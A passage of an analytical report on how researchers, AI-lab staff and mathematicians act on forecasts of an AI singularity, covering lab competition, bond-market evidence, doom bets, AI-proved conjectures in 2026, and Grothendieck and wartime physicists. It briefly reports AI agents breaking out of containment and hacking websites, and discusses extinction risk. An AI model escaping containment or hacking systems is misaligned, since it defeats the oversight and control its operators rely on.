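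At least one signatory did leave. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. According to Fortune (2026), he said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

Those who stay usually point to competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard model, in which each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both held back. A company that stops alone loses customers, staff and influence over what happens, while its rivals carry on. Leo Gao of OpenAI argues in his comment on the letter that nobody is willing to stop unilaterally, so survival depends on coordination. On this account, someone can sincerely fear the race and ask the government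 to restrain it while still taking part in it.

The dilemma explains why a company already in the race keeps racing, but to justify entering, its leaders need the further claim that they will build superintelligence more safely than their competitors. Suppose the chance of disaster is 30% if a rival builds the first superintelligence and 20% if the company does, and the company has a 50% chance of being first. Entering then reduces the overall risk from 30% to 25%. But an extra competitor also makes everyone hurry, which leaves less time for safety work. If the hurry adds 3 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, entering still lowers the total to 28%, but if it adds 8 points, entering raises the total to 33%.

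These figures are made up. Nobody knows the real ones, and the disagreement is largely about what they are. Defenders of working from inside think the safety advantage is large, or that the race would be just as fast without them. Critics think a well-run competitor speeds up the race and overrates its own carefulness. An employee faces a similar problem on a smaller scale. If she resigns, her company will probably hire someone nearly as good, so leaving does little to slow it down. For the same reason, she can claim only limited good from staying, unless she does safety work that her replacement would not do or has real influence over decisions.

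On 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a public attack on the company's version of the argument. The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, despite its own warnings that people could lose control of such AI or that a few could use it to gain too much power, and conclude that Anthropic is not a safe AI company. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the complaint as a disconnect between branding and conduct, in effect accusing a whole company of a belief–action gap.

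*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the Center's more specific charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it, has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, and in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The last charge is the most telling, because a promise to pause whatever competitors do is a sacrifice that would distinguish a company that meant its warnings from one that only found them useful. A defender can reply that the promise was a mistake from the start because of the prisoner's dilemma, and that Anthropic has asked for binding rules instead. Axios reports that in June Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

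The statement is weaker evidence about its own signatories, because a person can sign it whether they think the singularity is near, distant or a marketing device. The signatories include the safety researcher Nate Soares, three Fields Medal winners, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

Soares (2026) makes a more careful case in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He admits he has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one would do it more safely than others. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility also has a greater one, to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By that standard, working inside an AI company can be consistent with fearing what it builds, but the believer should also be visibly trying to end the race. Signing the July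 letter goes only a small way toward meeting that standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits Anthropic with some bold stands that involved substantial sacrifice, but thinks a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires.

### What interest rates show

One contributor to the LessWrong thread suggested going further than saving less and taking out a mortgage now, since a friendly superintelligence may make everyone so rich that the debt no longer matters. If many investors thought this way, plenty of people would want to borrow and few would want to lend, so interest rates would rise.

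The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish turned this idea into a test in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what investors know. A lender gives up spending now to spend more later, but the repayment is worthless if everyone is dead by then, and extra money hardly matters if everyone is enormously rich. Both prospects make people less willing to lend, so both should push up the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation). The test therefore doesn't depend on whether investors expect AI to go well or badly.

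In the standard model of saving, the real rate is approximately

r = ρ + δ + γg,

where ρ is people's ordinary impatience, δ is the yearly probability of extinction, g is the expected growth in what people consume, and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. With γ = 1, as in the earlier example of saving for retirement, one percentage point of extra growth raises the interest rate by one point. If investors were sure that the economy was about to grow by 30% a year, they would want more than 30% interest on a loan.

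The chemist's beliefs give a less extreme example. Over the next five years, she sees a 40% chance of normal life, a 15% chance of extinction and a 45% chance that the machines arrive and things go well. Suppose that in the last case everyone is consuming ten times as much by the end of the five years, so that with γ = 1 an extra coin is worth a tenth of what it would otherwise be. A coin repaid after five years is then worth

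0.4 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.445

of its usual value to her. To lend at all, she would want about 2.25 times the usual repayment, which is almost 18% a year on top of the normal rate. Even if a good singularity made nobody richer, the risk of extinction alone would add about 3.3% a year.

The bond market showed nothing like this. At the end of 2022, the real interest rate on 30-year US government bonds was about 1.6%, and earlier that year it had been below zero. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors were not expecting transformative AI of either kind within thirty years. They argued that people who disagreed should either borrow and bet against long-term bonds or reconsider their timelines.

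Rates have gone up since, but not by much. By late 2025 the real rate on 30-year bonds was around 2.5%. Central banks had raised their rates to fight inflation and governments were borrowing heavily, so it is hard to attribute the increase to AI. The AI industry's need for money also pushes up rates, and would do so even if nobody expected a singularity. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon cite an estimate that American investment in AI will exceed $800 billion in 2026.

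Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to get around this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by looking at how bond yields changed when companies released major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made investors think a singularity more likely, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and stayed lower over the following weeks. In the standard model, that means investors came to expect less growth in consumption, or came to think extinction and extreme abundance less likely. There were only a few releases to study, and other news also moves bonds, but the result doesn't support the idea that markets were gradually coming to expect a singularity.

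The test is better at ruling out widespread confidence than at ruling out modest worry. If investors gave the chemist's scenarios a tenth of her probabilities, with a 6% chance of superhuman AI within five years instead of 60%, the normal rate would rise by only about 1.1 percentage points. Other influences on interest rates could easily hide an increase of that size.

Several objections concern how believers would behave. Some may save more, because they expect to lose their jobs or want a claim on what the machines produce, and enough such saving could hold interest rates down. Whether it does depends on what they save in. In the model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, people compete for such a claim, and one-year interest rates still rise to between 10 and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition.

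Second, nobody can easily profit from correcting the price. An investor who thinks interest rates are too low can bet that long-term bonds will fall, but she makes money only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful. If the disaster comes without warning, her bet never pays. She can still gain by borrowing cheaply and spending the money now, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out, but banks limit how much anyone can borrow against a salary. A few thousand convinced researchers could all borrow this way without moving the market for US government debt.

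Investors may also be wrong. Superforecasters and experts have recently underestimated AI progress, and fund managers have no obvious advantage over them. For the question of what believers do, though, whether the market is right matters less than whose money is in it. Low interest rates are good evidence that the owners of most of the world's wealth either don't hold the chemist's belief or don't invest as if they do. The rates can't show which, and they provide almost no evidence about the small group of researchers who do hold it.

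### Bets on the end of the world

A bet makes one person's belief easier to see. Nobody can collect after the end of the world, so the person who expects it has to receive the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. In 2024 Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn, two members of the effective altruism community, made a larger bet of the same kind, for €10,000, on whether AI will kill everyone by the end of 2027.

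Caplan's bet is also a 13-year loan at about 5.5% real interest, which makes it hard to infer Yudkowsky's probability of doom from whether he accepts. If a dollar is worth the same to him in either year, he should accept when 200 × (1 − p) is less than 100, where p is his probability of doom by 2030. That requires p to be above 50%. But if he could borrow the same $100 from a bank at 3%, he would owe only $147 in 2030, and he would likewise repay nothing if the world ended first. The bank loan is cheaper whatever he believes, so taking Caplan's money makes financial sense only for someone who can't borrow on better terms.

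The sums are also too small to affect how either man lives. Yudkowsky said at the time that part of the appeal was Caplan's record of winning his bets, which he hoped would work in the world's favor. He mainly risked some embarrassment in 2030, and he had already accepted that risk by publishing his views. A believer would reveal more by borrowing heavily at a high rate and spending the money on something that would be foolish if the world carried on. The parent who put off a second child has already risked far more than Caplan or Yudkowsky, and cannot get the years back if the forecast is wrong.

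## What did mathematicians do in 2026, when AI began to settle their hardest problems?

Small bets are weak evidence of what believers would do if the forecast started to come true. For mathematicians, part of it did come true in 2026. In April 2025, Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* described mathematicians who ignored the latest developments in AI and carried on with their usual work, but by October 2026 those developments had become hard to ignore.

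In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 guess about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing idea in algebra, with an equation. Howlett (2026) describes it in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* as the length of a tweet. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The problem is one of seven Millennium problems, each with a million-dollar prize. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results at once, and on 20 November Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

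Opinions of AI changed almost as fast. In an interview published in December 2025, the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin said that AI was useful mainly for writing and transcription. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) records that by August 2026 he was saying the leading models surpassed him on some tasks.

These results are relevant to one premise of the argument for dropping other work, that machines will make the findings of ordinary research easy to get. They don't show that mathematicians have more valuable work to do instead.

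### Aaronson's five reasons in 2008

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had explained long before these events why he was not changing his work. After reading Kurzweil's book, he wrote *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), which gives five reasons for not spending his life on the singularity.

1. *Easier questions come first.* Aaronson also didn't spend his life on P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Researchers couldn't yet answer much easier questions that they would probably have to settle first, and he thought the same was true of human-level AI.
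2. *A distant goal may be the wrong goal.* The further away something is, the likelier it is that people will discover on the way why they shouldn't have wanted it.
3. *Other people are already working on it.* There was little worth saying about the singularity, and a few people were saying it well. This was an argument from comparative advantage.
4. *The Doomsday Argument.* If humanity has billions of glorious years ahead, people alive now are among the very first humans, which would be a surprising coincidence. Perhaps there won't be that many later people. Aaronson treated this only as a check on optimism.
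5. *His own experience of AI.* He had programmed robots to pass a ball, which taught him little about intelligence. If forced to guess, he would have said that human-level AI was many centuries or millennia away, though he allowed for surprises.

In the comments, Yudkowsky attacked the last of these. He argued that AI feels very hard to anyone who doesn't know how to build it, so people mistake their ignorance for knowledge that it is far away. Flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible even when they were five years off. Aaronson replied that he was only making a probabilistic guess, and that physicists in the 1930s had understood fairly quickly what an atomic bomb would take. He also doubted that AI had a single key that somebody might find next year, and thought it was more like cancer or climate change, a problem with "a million little keys". Many other things could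 transform the world next year, such as a plague or a message from extraterrestrials, and he had no idea how to assign probabilities to them. So he would work on what seemed interesting or important and keep his ears open.

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, argued that preparation has to come first. People can normally correct their mistakes, but they won't get a second attempt if they build a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Aaronson said he understood the argument but wondered how much anyone could achieve by thinking about it so early. If AI was centuries away, he said, preparing might even do harm. Nesov answered that nobody knew it was early, and that if someone found the key to building AI in five years, no research community would understand the problem.

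### From OpenAI to "wonders and terrors"

Aaronson did change his work, before most of his colleagues had used a chatbot. In June 2022 he took leave from Texas to work on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI, initially for a year but eventually for two. His best-known project there was a watermark for machine-written text. A language model usually has several plausible next words, and his scheme chooses among them using a pseudo-random rule based on a secret key. The text reads normally, but anyone with the key can detect the pattern. Pseudo-randomness is a standard topic in his field, so he was using skills he already had. He has since turned to teaching, with a new course on alignment theory.

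A week after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalled that sceptics of an AI takeover used to say there would be plenty of warning. They said the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites, and machines solved major mathematical problems, perhaps even Millennium problems. Twenty years ago, he writes, his most conservative colleagues would have agreed. Now that these things have happened, he complains, people deny that they ever counted as signs and name another sign for next year.

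He imagines sending the news of those few weeks back to 2006 and asks whether it would have looked like the beginning of a singularity. He thinks it obviously would have, and concludes that the singularity has already started but is "wildly unevenly distributed". He still unloads the dishwasher, but he doesn't expect ever again to prove a theorem because anyone needs him to. If he proves one, it will be for enjoyment or edification. He also says that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and that he himself was wrong.

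Aaronson uses "singularity" more loosely than this report does, since most plans outside mathematics still hold. But his complaint about warning signs is sound, and simple arithmetic shows how much such a sign should change a sceptic's mind. Suppose a sceptic in 2006 gave a 5% chance to a singularity in her lifetime, and thought a machine was ten times as likely to solve a Millennium problem by 2026 with a singularity coming as without one. Her odds rise from 1:19 to 10:19, so she should now give it about a 34% chance.

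She can reasonably revise how strong she thinks the sign is. Chess once seemed to require general intelligence, but then a program that could do nothing else beat the world champion. If she decides that proving theorems is also narrower than she had thought, she might lower the factor of ten to three. Her credence should still rise from 5% to 14%. To stay at 5%, she would have to say that such a proof was just as likely with no singularity coming, which is not what she said in 2006. If AI agents breaking out of containment were a second sign, independent of the first and also worth a factor of three, her credence would be 32%.

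When a commenter asked in 2008 how anyone would recognise greater-than-human intelligence, Aaronson suggested the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis in a second or less. Another commenter thought this set the bar far too high, because machines only ten or a hundred times better than people at designing AI would make things very strange.

The Princeton mathematician Sergiu Klainerman thinks the new results are weak evidence of what is coming. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) accepts that many of the proofs are correct but argues that they don't show that AI can invent new concepts or keep improving itself without people. He compares such self-improvement to making life from ordinary chemicals. Biologists have produced many of the parts but still can't get them to sustain one another. His argument is the evasion Aaronson complains about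 only if he had earlier named such proofs as a sign.

His claim about concepts already looks doubtful, though. One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems computers can't efficiently find even slightly better approximate answers than they can now. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. In messages Aaronson published in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she called the paper horribly written but said that it invents "a completely new bizarre code". The code is at least a new construction, though it may not grow into a theory. The comparison with artificial life is also less persuasive now that METR has found AI speeding up AI research, although people still direct that work.

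In November, a couple of days before the Riemann proof, Moshkovitz told her husband, Aaronson, that water was still leaking in their house. He began to reply that many of the smartest people he knew expected the end of the known world in 12 to 18 months. "We should still fix the leak," she said (*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). She was right even on that timeline, since a leak can ruin a floor in much less than a year.

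### Which of the 2008 reasons survived?

Aaronson's guess of centuries or millennia did not hold up. Yudkowsky had not given a date either, but he had the better argument, that Aaronson should have been far less sure of a long wait. Aaronson may still have been right that AI requires many small breakthroughs. Systems that play Go, write text and produce code arrived one after another, but he misjudged how quickly researchers would make the next breakthrough.

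Starting with easier questions is still good advice for someone choosing a theorem to prove. P versus NP was still open on 20 November, and Aaronson called it the "Final Boss" of the mathematics people have cared about. The same advice was poor for AI, because engineers built machines that prove theorems without first settling what intelligence is. The worry about distant goals no longer applies once the goal is close, though it may still apply to uploading brains.

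The events of 2026 don't affect the Doomsday Argument. It was never a strong reason for researchers to continue their existing work, since anyone who finds it convincing should worry more about extinction in the near future.

The argument from comparative advantage has held up best, but it now supports a different choice. In 2008 it was a reason for Aaronson to leave the subject to the few people who specialised in it. By 2022 a company had models he could study and a problem that suited his training, so the same argument was a reason to work there.

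Aaronson's question to Nesov, about what early work could have achieved, is still open. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a forum post by an academic mathematician, estimates that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would not come close to solving the problem. Aaronson could cite that as evidence that starting early didn't help, and Nesov as evidence that too few people started.

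### Two reasons to stop proving theorems

A mathematician might stop doing mathematics because machines now do it, or because something else has become more urgent. In 2026 people often gave both reasons together, but either can be true without the other. If AI could prove every theorem and threatened nobody, mathematicians would have little reason to race to settle conjectures and no need to work on safety. If AI were dangerous but no good at mathematics, theorems would be as valuable as ever to anyone who survived, but some mathematicians should still leave the field to work on safety.

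The two reasons also interact. Suppose a mathematician starts with the same figures as the chemist, so she should move to AI safety if her credence is above 71%. Machines then take over most of her work, so that moving loses her only 1 unit instead of 4 if the singularity doesn't come. If the gain is still 3 and the switching cost is still 1, her threshold falls to (1 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 50%, even though AI is no more dangerous than before. But if she has nothing to contribute to safety, her gain is zero and her threshold is 200%, so she has no reason to move there, however good machines become at her old job. She may need to change how she does mathematics instead.

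### Leaving for a company, and leaving for safety

The number theorist Ken Ono left academia for Axiom Math, an AI start-up. Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, he spoke to about 150 students, postdocs and professors at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), he told them, "You might be graduating into a profession that might not even exist", and advised them to brace themselves. The audience was angry and frustrated, and interrupted every slide with questions. One student wasn't sure what the point of the talk was.

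Later in the article, Ono promised mathematicians' "very best" efforts to prevent what the students feared. One student, whose hands were shaking, replied, "What are you doing? What is your 'very best'?" On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) wanted to know what Ono answered and complained that the article doesn't say. The anger is understandable, because the students were hearing a forecast without a plan from someone who had already found another job.

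Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won a Fields Medal in July for his part in proving the André–Oort conjecture, then announced he would join OpenAI to work on AI safety. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* says he was leaving the university, but Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, says he took leave. Leave is more likely, because Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* still called him a Toronto professor in September. By then he had also co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), where he is scientific director. Neither September report says whether he kept the OpenAI job.

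Tsimerman clearly moved because of urgency. He had watched AI with growing concern for a decade, and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper on ways it could lead to the death of all or almost all of humanity. He calls safety the most important question of our time. The year's results must have mattered too, since he had tried to solve the problem that OpenAI's model settled in May, and he told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years. Klainerman calls that prediction irresponsible and says it demoralises young mathematicians. He also argues that the year's proofs don't justify such certainty, because he thinks the main purpose of mathematics is to find and understand concepts, not to prove theorems.

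MAISI has an initial $10 million from the funder Coefficient Giving and plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. The first full semester starts in January 2027. MAISI will skip peer review when review would slow its work. Tsimerman says it would be thrilled if someone else solved the problem before it opened, which is the right attitude if the aim is to have the answer in time. At Toronto, Yevgeny Liokumovich taught the Fields Institute's graduate course *Mathematics for AI Safety* this autumn, with room for 60 students.

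### Tao on understanding

Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, has not left mathematics. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), based on his lecture at the July congress, he asks readers to suppose, whether or not they believe or like it, that AI will soon do a reasonable fraction of research-level work. He then asks what mathematicians were trying to achieve in the first place.

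In the past, Tao says, solving a hard problem usually also produced a new technique, trained students and built a community, so solved problems could serve as a proxy for mathematicians' other goals. An AI that optimises only for solutions can solve problems without achieving those goals. Tao divides the process into finding a proof, checking it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory. AI has sped up the first two stages much more than the rest, so proofs will accumulate faster than people can absorb them. He calls this a change from proof scarcity to proof abundance.

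Tao doesn't think mathematicians can rely on being better writers than machines. He expects machine exposition to improve considerably, and worries that it could become too smooth. Human authors tend to reveal which steps they found hard, through an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. He considers the last part of the process, digesting the result, safe because nobody can do it on behalf of a whole community.

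Tao has also argued that a premature AI solution can be a net loss. In a passage quoted in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026), he says that mathematicians mostly pose pure problems because people's attempts to solve them develop the field. By Bostrom's measure, having a proof sooner is a gain. If Tao is right, an unsolved problem can be worth more to mathematicians than its answer, at least for a while. Moshkovitz's example partly supports him, since she went straight from trying to prove her conjecture to trying to work out, with help from OpenAI's Astra, what the machine had done.

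At Harvard in November, Tao advised students to sort what they do into skills they want to keep and skills they are willing to lose. Harvard FAS's *In a dark moment for mathematics* (2026) reports that he hands most of his coding and literature searches to AI and does the mathematics himself.

Moving from proving theorems to explaining them is easier for Tao than for someone looking for a first job. Mathematicians have long ranked explaining below proving, and Bessis quotes G. H. Hardy calling exposition "work for second-rate minds". According to Baker, the journal editors he knows increasingly agree that they should judge a paper by its mathematics, however much of it AI produced, so hiring committees that have used publications to measure a candidate's ability now need another measure. Until they find one, a postdoc who gives up theorems for exposition is taking a considerable risk.

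### Braverman on deciding what matters

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), a guest post on Aaronson's blog, the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman says his colleagues keep asking what will happen to mathematics, as if they were spectators, when they should ask what they want to happen. He argues that most true theorems have no direct application and matter only because mathematicians care about them, so once proofs are easy to produce, mathematicians can and should change what they reward. He compares this to appraisers marking down gold on the day someone invents alchemy, which nobody would call moving the goalposts.

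Braverman's view is compatible with Aaronson's complaint about people who explain away warning signs. Aaronson objects to changing what counts as evidence for a forecast after the evidence has arrived, whereas Braverman is revising a judgment about what is worthwhile, not making a forecast. A mathematician could consistently accept that the Riemann proof makes a singularity more likely and still decide to care less about proofs.

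Braverman also gives a practical reason for staying. When machines do most of the thinking, a society that wants to keep control of them will need many people who can follow a technical argument. Supporting academic research mathematicians costs little because, by his count, the United States has only about 8,000 of them.

Braverman is right that no machine can decide what matters to people. But a community can decide that its work is valuable without making it urgent, so Tsimerman could agree with Braverman and still go to San Francisco. Braverman's argument also depends on plenty of mathematicians continuing to do mathematics, because he thinks they can't otherwise be a credible authority on what matters.

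The mathematician Weinreich goes much further, calling for "total opposition to artificial mathematics", with jobs reserved for people who avoid AI and more credit for papers written without it. *Math after AI* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, objects that this makes sense only if mathematics is a form of human expression, because anyone who cares about the applications of mathematics can't refuse to use a discovery just because a machine made it.

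### Carrying on

Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a tenured number theorist who makes videos for students, advises them to "keep calm and carry on studying math". His *What should we tell our students?* (2026) includes a letter from an undergraduate who has felt lost for months and asks whether there will still be room for people who have passion but aren't the brightest. Lozano-Robledo fears that mathematics is about to lose a generation, because many students who were heading for graduate school a year ago are now considering alternatives such as law.

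He argues that nobody knows what will happen, and that AI companies preparing to sell shares want the public to think their models can solve anything. They announce their successes but never say how much they spent on failures. OpenAI spent about $15 million on Navier–Stokes alone. If a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts at that price, mathematicians will still have plenty to do.

This is a good reason to distrust announcements, but Tao cites a test that avoids the problem. In the second round of a project called First Proof, mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they had never put online, and experts graded every answer. Publicly available systems produced at least one essentially correct solution for seven of the ten, usually for tens to hundreds of dollars a problem. Lozano-Robledo warned that his advice might "age like milk", and the Riemann proof arrived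 six weeks later.

Matt Baker, who works on number theory and combinatorics, continues to do mathematics even though he expects AI to become as creative as the most creative living mathematicians, and probably more so. He uses it to prove theorems, write software and understand ideas that interest him, and he thinks people will go on doing mathematics for the same reason they still play chess. He also describes himself as angry and in mourning. His colleague Josephine Yu told him that reading mathematics had felt like joining a conversation with people across the centuries, and that machines talking to machines would now dominate it.

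Baker also mentions an AI safety researcher's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. He says this would "definitely suck", then returns to the future of mathematics. Nearly all his proposals, such as better teaching and more weight on exposition, respond to machines taking over mathematical work. If he believed the estimate, the risk of extinction would be a much stronger reason to change something, though not necessarily a reason for Baker in particular to stop doing mathematics.

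### "So what should I do now?"

*Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* reports that its author's colleagues now ask that question. A year earlier, the author got only incredulous stares when explaining the case that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The author has no good answer, and Aaronson doesn't know what to tell his graduate students about careers either. In September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society asked its president to declare an AI "emergency". Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, doubts that the conference held in response was what they wanted.

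According to the post, mathematicians are mostly afraid of losing their jobs, not their lives. This helps explain why the answers don't satisfy them. A mathematician whose work has been taken over by a machine wants to hear about another career or another way of doing mathematics. The people replying on the forum instead suggest ways to prevent extinction, and they disagree. One recommends research on enhancing human intelligence, another recommends a mathematical theory of mind, and a third says many open problems in alignment are too vague to work on or too hard to make progress on. Tsimerman sees the lack of good ideas as an attraction. He told Be Giant that mathematicians are extremely comfortable when they don't yet know the answers.

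The author has the more modest aim of persuading eminent mathematicians not to join OpenAI without having thought about extinction for five minutes, as some are now doing. Personal conversations have persuaded about 20 people that the chance of doom is above 5%, but such conversations depend on trust and are hard to repeat with strangers. Nobody has counted how many mathematicians have left for AI companies this year, or how many of them, like Tsimerman, went because they were afraid of what the companies were building.

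## What happened when earlier researchers and believers expected an upheaval?

Like Tsimerman, Alexander Grothendieck was a Fields medallist who turned from mathematics to human survival. He did so in 1970. Thirty years earlier, physicists had left their research for war work. In 1954 a small group in the American Midwest gave up jobs and possessions because of a prophecy, and in 2021 three environmental researchers urged climate scientists to stop much of their research.

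### Grothendieck and Survivre

Grothendieck was 42 and had spent about 25 years on mathematics when he left his research institute near Paris. He resigned because the institute took military money, according to the introduction to his *Allons-nous continuer la recherche scientifique ?* (1972). This is the French text of a lecture he gave to hundreds of physicists and technicians at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva.

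Grothendieck gave a broader reason for abandoning research altogether. The English translation of his talk, *Will we continue scientific research?* (Grothendieck, 1972), records him saying that the problems threatening human survival were so urgent that it seemed "a folly" to spend effort on pure science. He first planned to study biology for several years and then apply mathematics to it. But in July 1970 he and some friends founded a group called Survivre ("Survive") to work on those problems directly, and he lost interest in research for its own sake overnight. He said he had never regretted it.

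His second argument was that science was part of the danger. He said that none of the great threats to the species would exist in its present form if science had stayed as it was in 1900. He thought even the purest research did harm, because it supported a society that credits a few experts with knowledge and leaves everyone else feeling ignorant. When he asked colleagues why they did research, most said they enjoyed it or needed the salary. He replied that nobody pays people to play marbles, however well they play, and that the pleasure of the brilliant came at the expense of ordinary scientists, many of whom experienced research as servitude.

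The argument that survival is urgent implies that a mathematician should stop only if he can do something more useful, while the argument that research is harmful implies that he should stop even if he then does nothing. The second argument is much weaker. A world with the science of 1900 would have neither hydrogen bombs nor antibiotics, and Grothendieck did not weigh the harm of one against the benefit of the other.

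The first argument did not hold for him in practice, because he never found a task that used his abilities. He told the CERN audience that in two years of trying to help humanity survive, his scientific knowledge had never been useful, though his fame had. Universities invited him to lecture on mathematics, and he accepted on condition that he could also hold a debate on these larger questions. This way he visited about twenty North American campuses in three weeks.

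Survivre had about 50 or 60 members, including the mathematicians Claude Chevalley and Pierre Samuel. According to the French activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre, its journal sold 1,300 copies in January 1971 and 12,500 in 1972. By then the members found the threats so entangled that they despaired of solving any one without solving all the others. They decided that industrial civilisation offered no solution and renamed the group Survivre et Vivre ("Survive and Live"). Grothendieck soon left, and the group dissolved in 1975. A contemporary quoted in *Chapter 8. The Provocateur*, part of a biography, remembered Grothendieck's ideas on saving energy as naive about the scale of the problem, but thought he had grasped its urgency sooner than his colleagues.

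Grothendieck returned to university life in 1973 and taught as a professor at Montpellier until 1988. In 1990 he withdrew to a village in the Pyrenees and lived as a hermit until his death in 2014, as Pièces et main d'œuvre record in their preface to his *Allons-nous continuer la recherche ?* (1972). He never resumed his old role, though in the 1980s he wrote long mathematical manuscripts that other people developed.

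It is hard to say what mathematics lost when Grothendieck left. Scharlau, in *Who Is Alexander Grothendieck?*, credits him with completely rebuilding algebraic geometry, which made possible Pierre Deligne's last step in proving the Weil conjectures, Gerd Faltings's proof of the Mordell conjecture and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. All three results came after he had left, Deligne's within about four years, so his successors could evidently use what he had built. But he published only four of the thirteen chapters he had planned for his treatise on the subject, and nobody knows what ideas he would have had next.

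### Physicists and the war

Unlike Grothendieck, the physicists who changed their work around 1940 had an urgent problem that needed their training and an organisation ready to employ them. The war had already started, so they didn't have to rely on a forecast. In Britain, Bernard Lovell put aside cosmic rays in 1939 to work on radar. In the United States, the Radiation Laboratory opened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the autumn of 1940, more than a year before the country entered the war. Its first job was to build radar around the cavity magnetron, a British device that produced powerful radio waves only a few centimetres long. I. I. Rabi left his experiments on atomic nuclei at Columbia University to join, and by 1945 the laboratory had nearly 4,000 staff. Allied aircraft used microwave radar to find submarines, among many other uses. Lewis's 1939 advice to Oxford students,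 to go on studying unless their country called them away, made an exception for people in these physicists' position.

The evidence for the atomic bomb project was more mixed. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees in Birmingham who were kept out of secret radar work because they were foreign, calculated that about a kilogram of the rare isotope uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. The figure was far too low, but they were right that a bomb was possible. Many physicists joined the project because they feared that Germany would build one first. Germany never came close, and by 1942 its army had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war.

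Joseph Rotblat left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany had no bomb to race against. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Some had new reasons to stay, such as ending the war with Japan quickly. But the chemist's calculation leaves out a drawback of joining a large organisation. A newcomer gets useful work at once, but she also acquires colleagues, a salary and half-finished work that make it hard to leave when her original reason disappears.

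Most of the physicists could go back to research after the war, and some went back better equipped. Lovell took army-surplus radar to a field at Jodrell Bank, near Manchester, to look for cosmic rays, and went on to found a radio observatory there. Edward Purcell, who had spent the war at the Radiation Laboratory, and two colleagues detected nuclear magnetic resonance in solid matter in December 1945. Hospital scanners now use this effect. The physicists also lost little standing by leaving, because so many of their rivals had left too. A chemist who stops her work on catalysts for five years while everyone else carries on will find it harder to return.

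### Climate researchers and the call to stop

Climate researchers have strong evidence of danger, and their ordinary work is already about it. *The tragedy of climate change science* (Glavovic, Smith and White, 2021) argued that the work's relevance to the danger was no longer a good reason to continue it. Governments had accepted the science for decades, yet global carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 67% since 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, published its first report.

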